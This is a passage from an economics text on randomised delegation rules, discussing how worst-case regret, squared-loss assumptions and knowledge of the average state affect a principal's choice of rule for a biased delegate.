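Randomising protects the principal only if the state does not depend on the outcome of the draw. Guo and Shmaya point out that a principal who also applied the worst-case standard to her own draws would be left with deterministic rules.

Even when the state is independent, the guarantee holds only on average over the draws. With a bias of 0.5, her loss from a fixed action of 0.5 is at most 0.25. Under He and colleagues' rule, she loses 0.35 if the state is 1 and the draw leaves only the default. In rare cases, the draw leaves only the default and an action of about 1.5. If the state is 0.46, the delegate takes the higher action, and she loses more than 1. For someone who will choose only once and could not survive a large loss, the fixed action may be better despite its higher regret.

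### Squared loss and the worst case

Squared loss simplifies the proofs because it reduces every random outcome to a mean and a variance. Without it, the rule still limits the principal's average loss to 0.166 at a bias of 0.5, whatever the delegate's attitude to risk, as long as he picks the permitted action nearest his ideal. Some other rule might then do better, though. But if he minds a shortfall more than an excess, he will cross the band too early. At state 0 he might take an action of 0.6 instead of the default, and she would lose 0.36. Her own losses may not be squared either. If any error above a certain size would be a disaster, average squared error is a poor measure of what she wants to avoid.

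Planning for the worst state also raises the principal's average loss if other states are likely. With a bias of 0.5 and every state equally likely, her average loss is 0.083 under a fixed action of 0.5 and 0.146 under the random rule. The prior that makes the random rule optimal puts nearly half its weight on the two most extreme states. If she finds that prior absurd, she has information about the state that the rule does not use.

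Knowing even a little about the prior can change the form of the best rule. Jia studies a principal who knows only the average state. If the bias is smaller than that average, the best rule is a random cap, and the delegate may choose anything below it. With an average state of 0.5 and a bias of 0.25, the cap is 1 half the time and otherwise between 0.5 and 1. Her largest average loss is about 0.054, compared with 0.059 if she does not know the average. A principal who can estimate the average state therefore needs neither a forbidden band nor a default below what the delegate wants.
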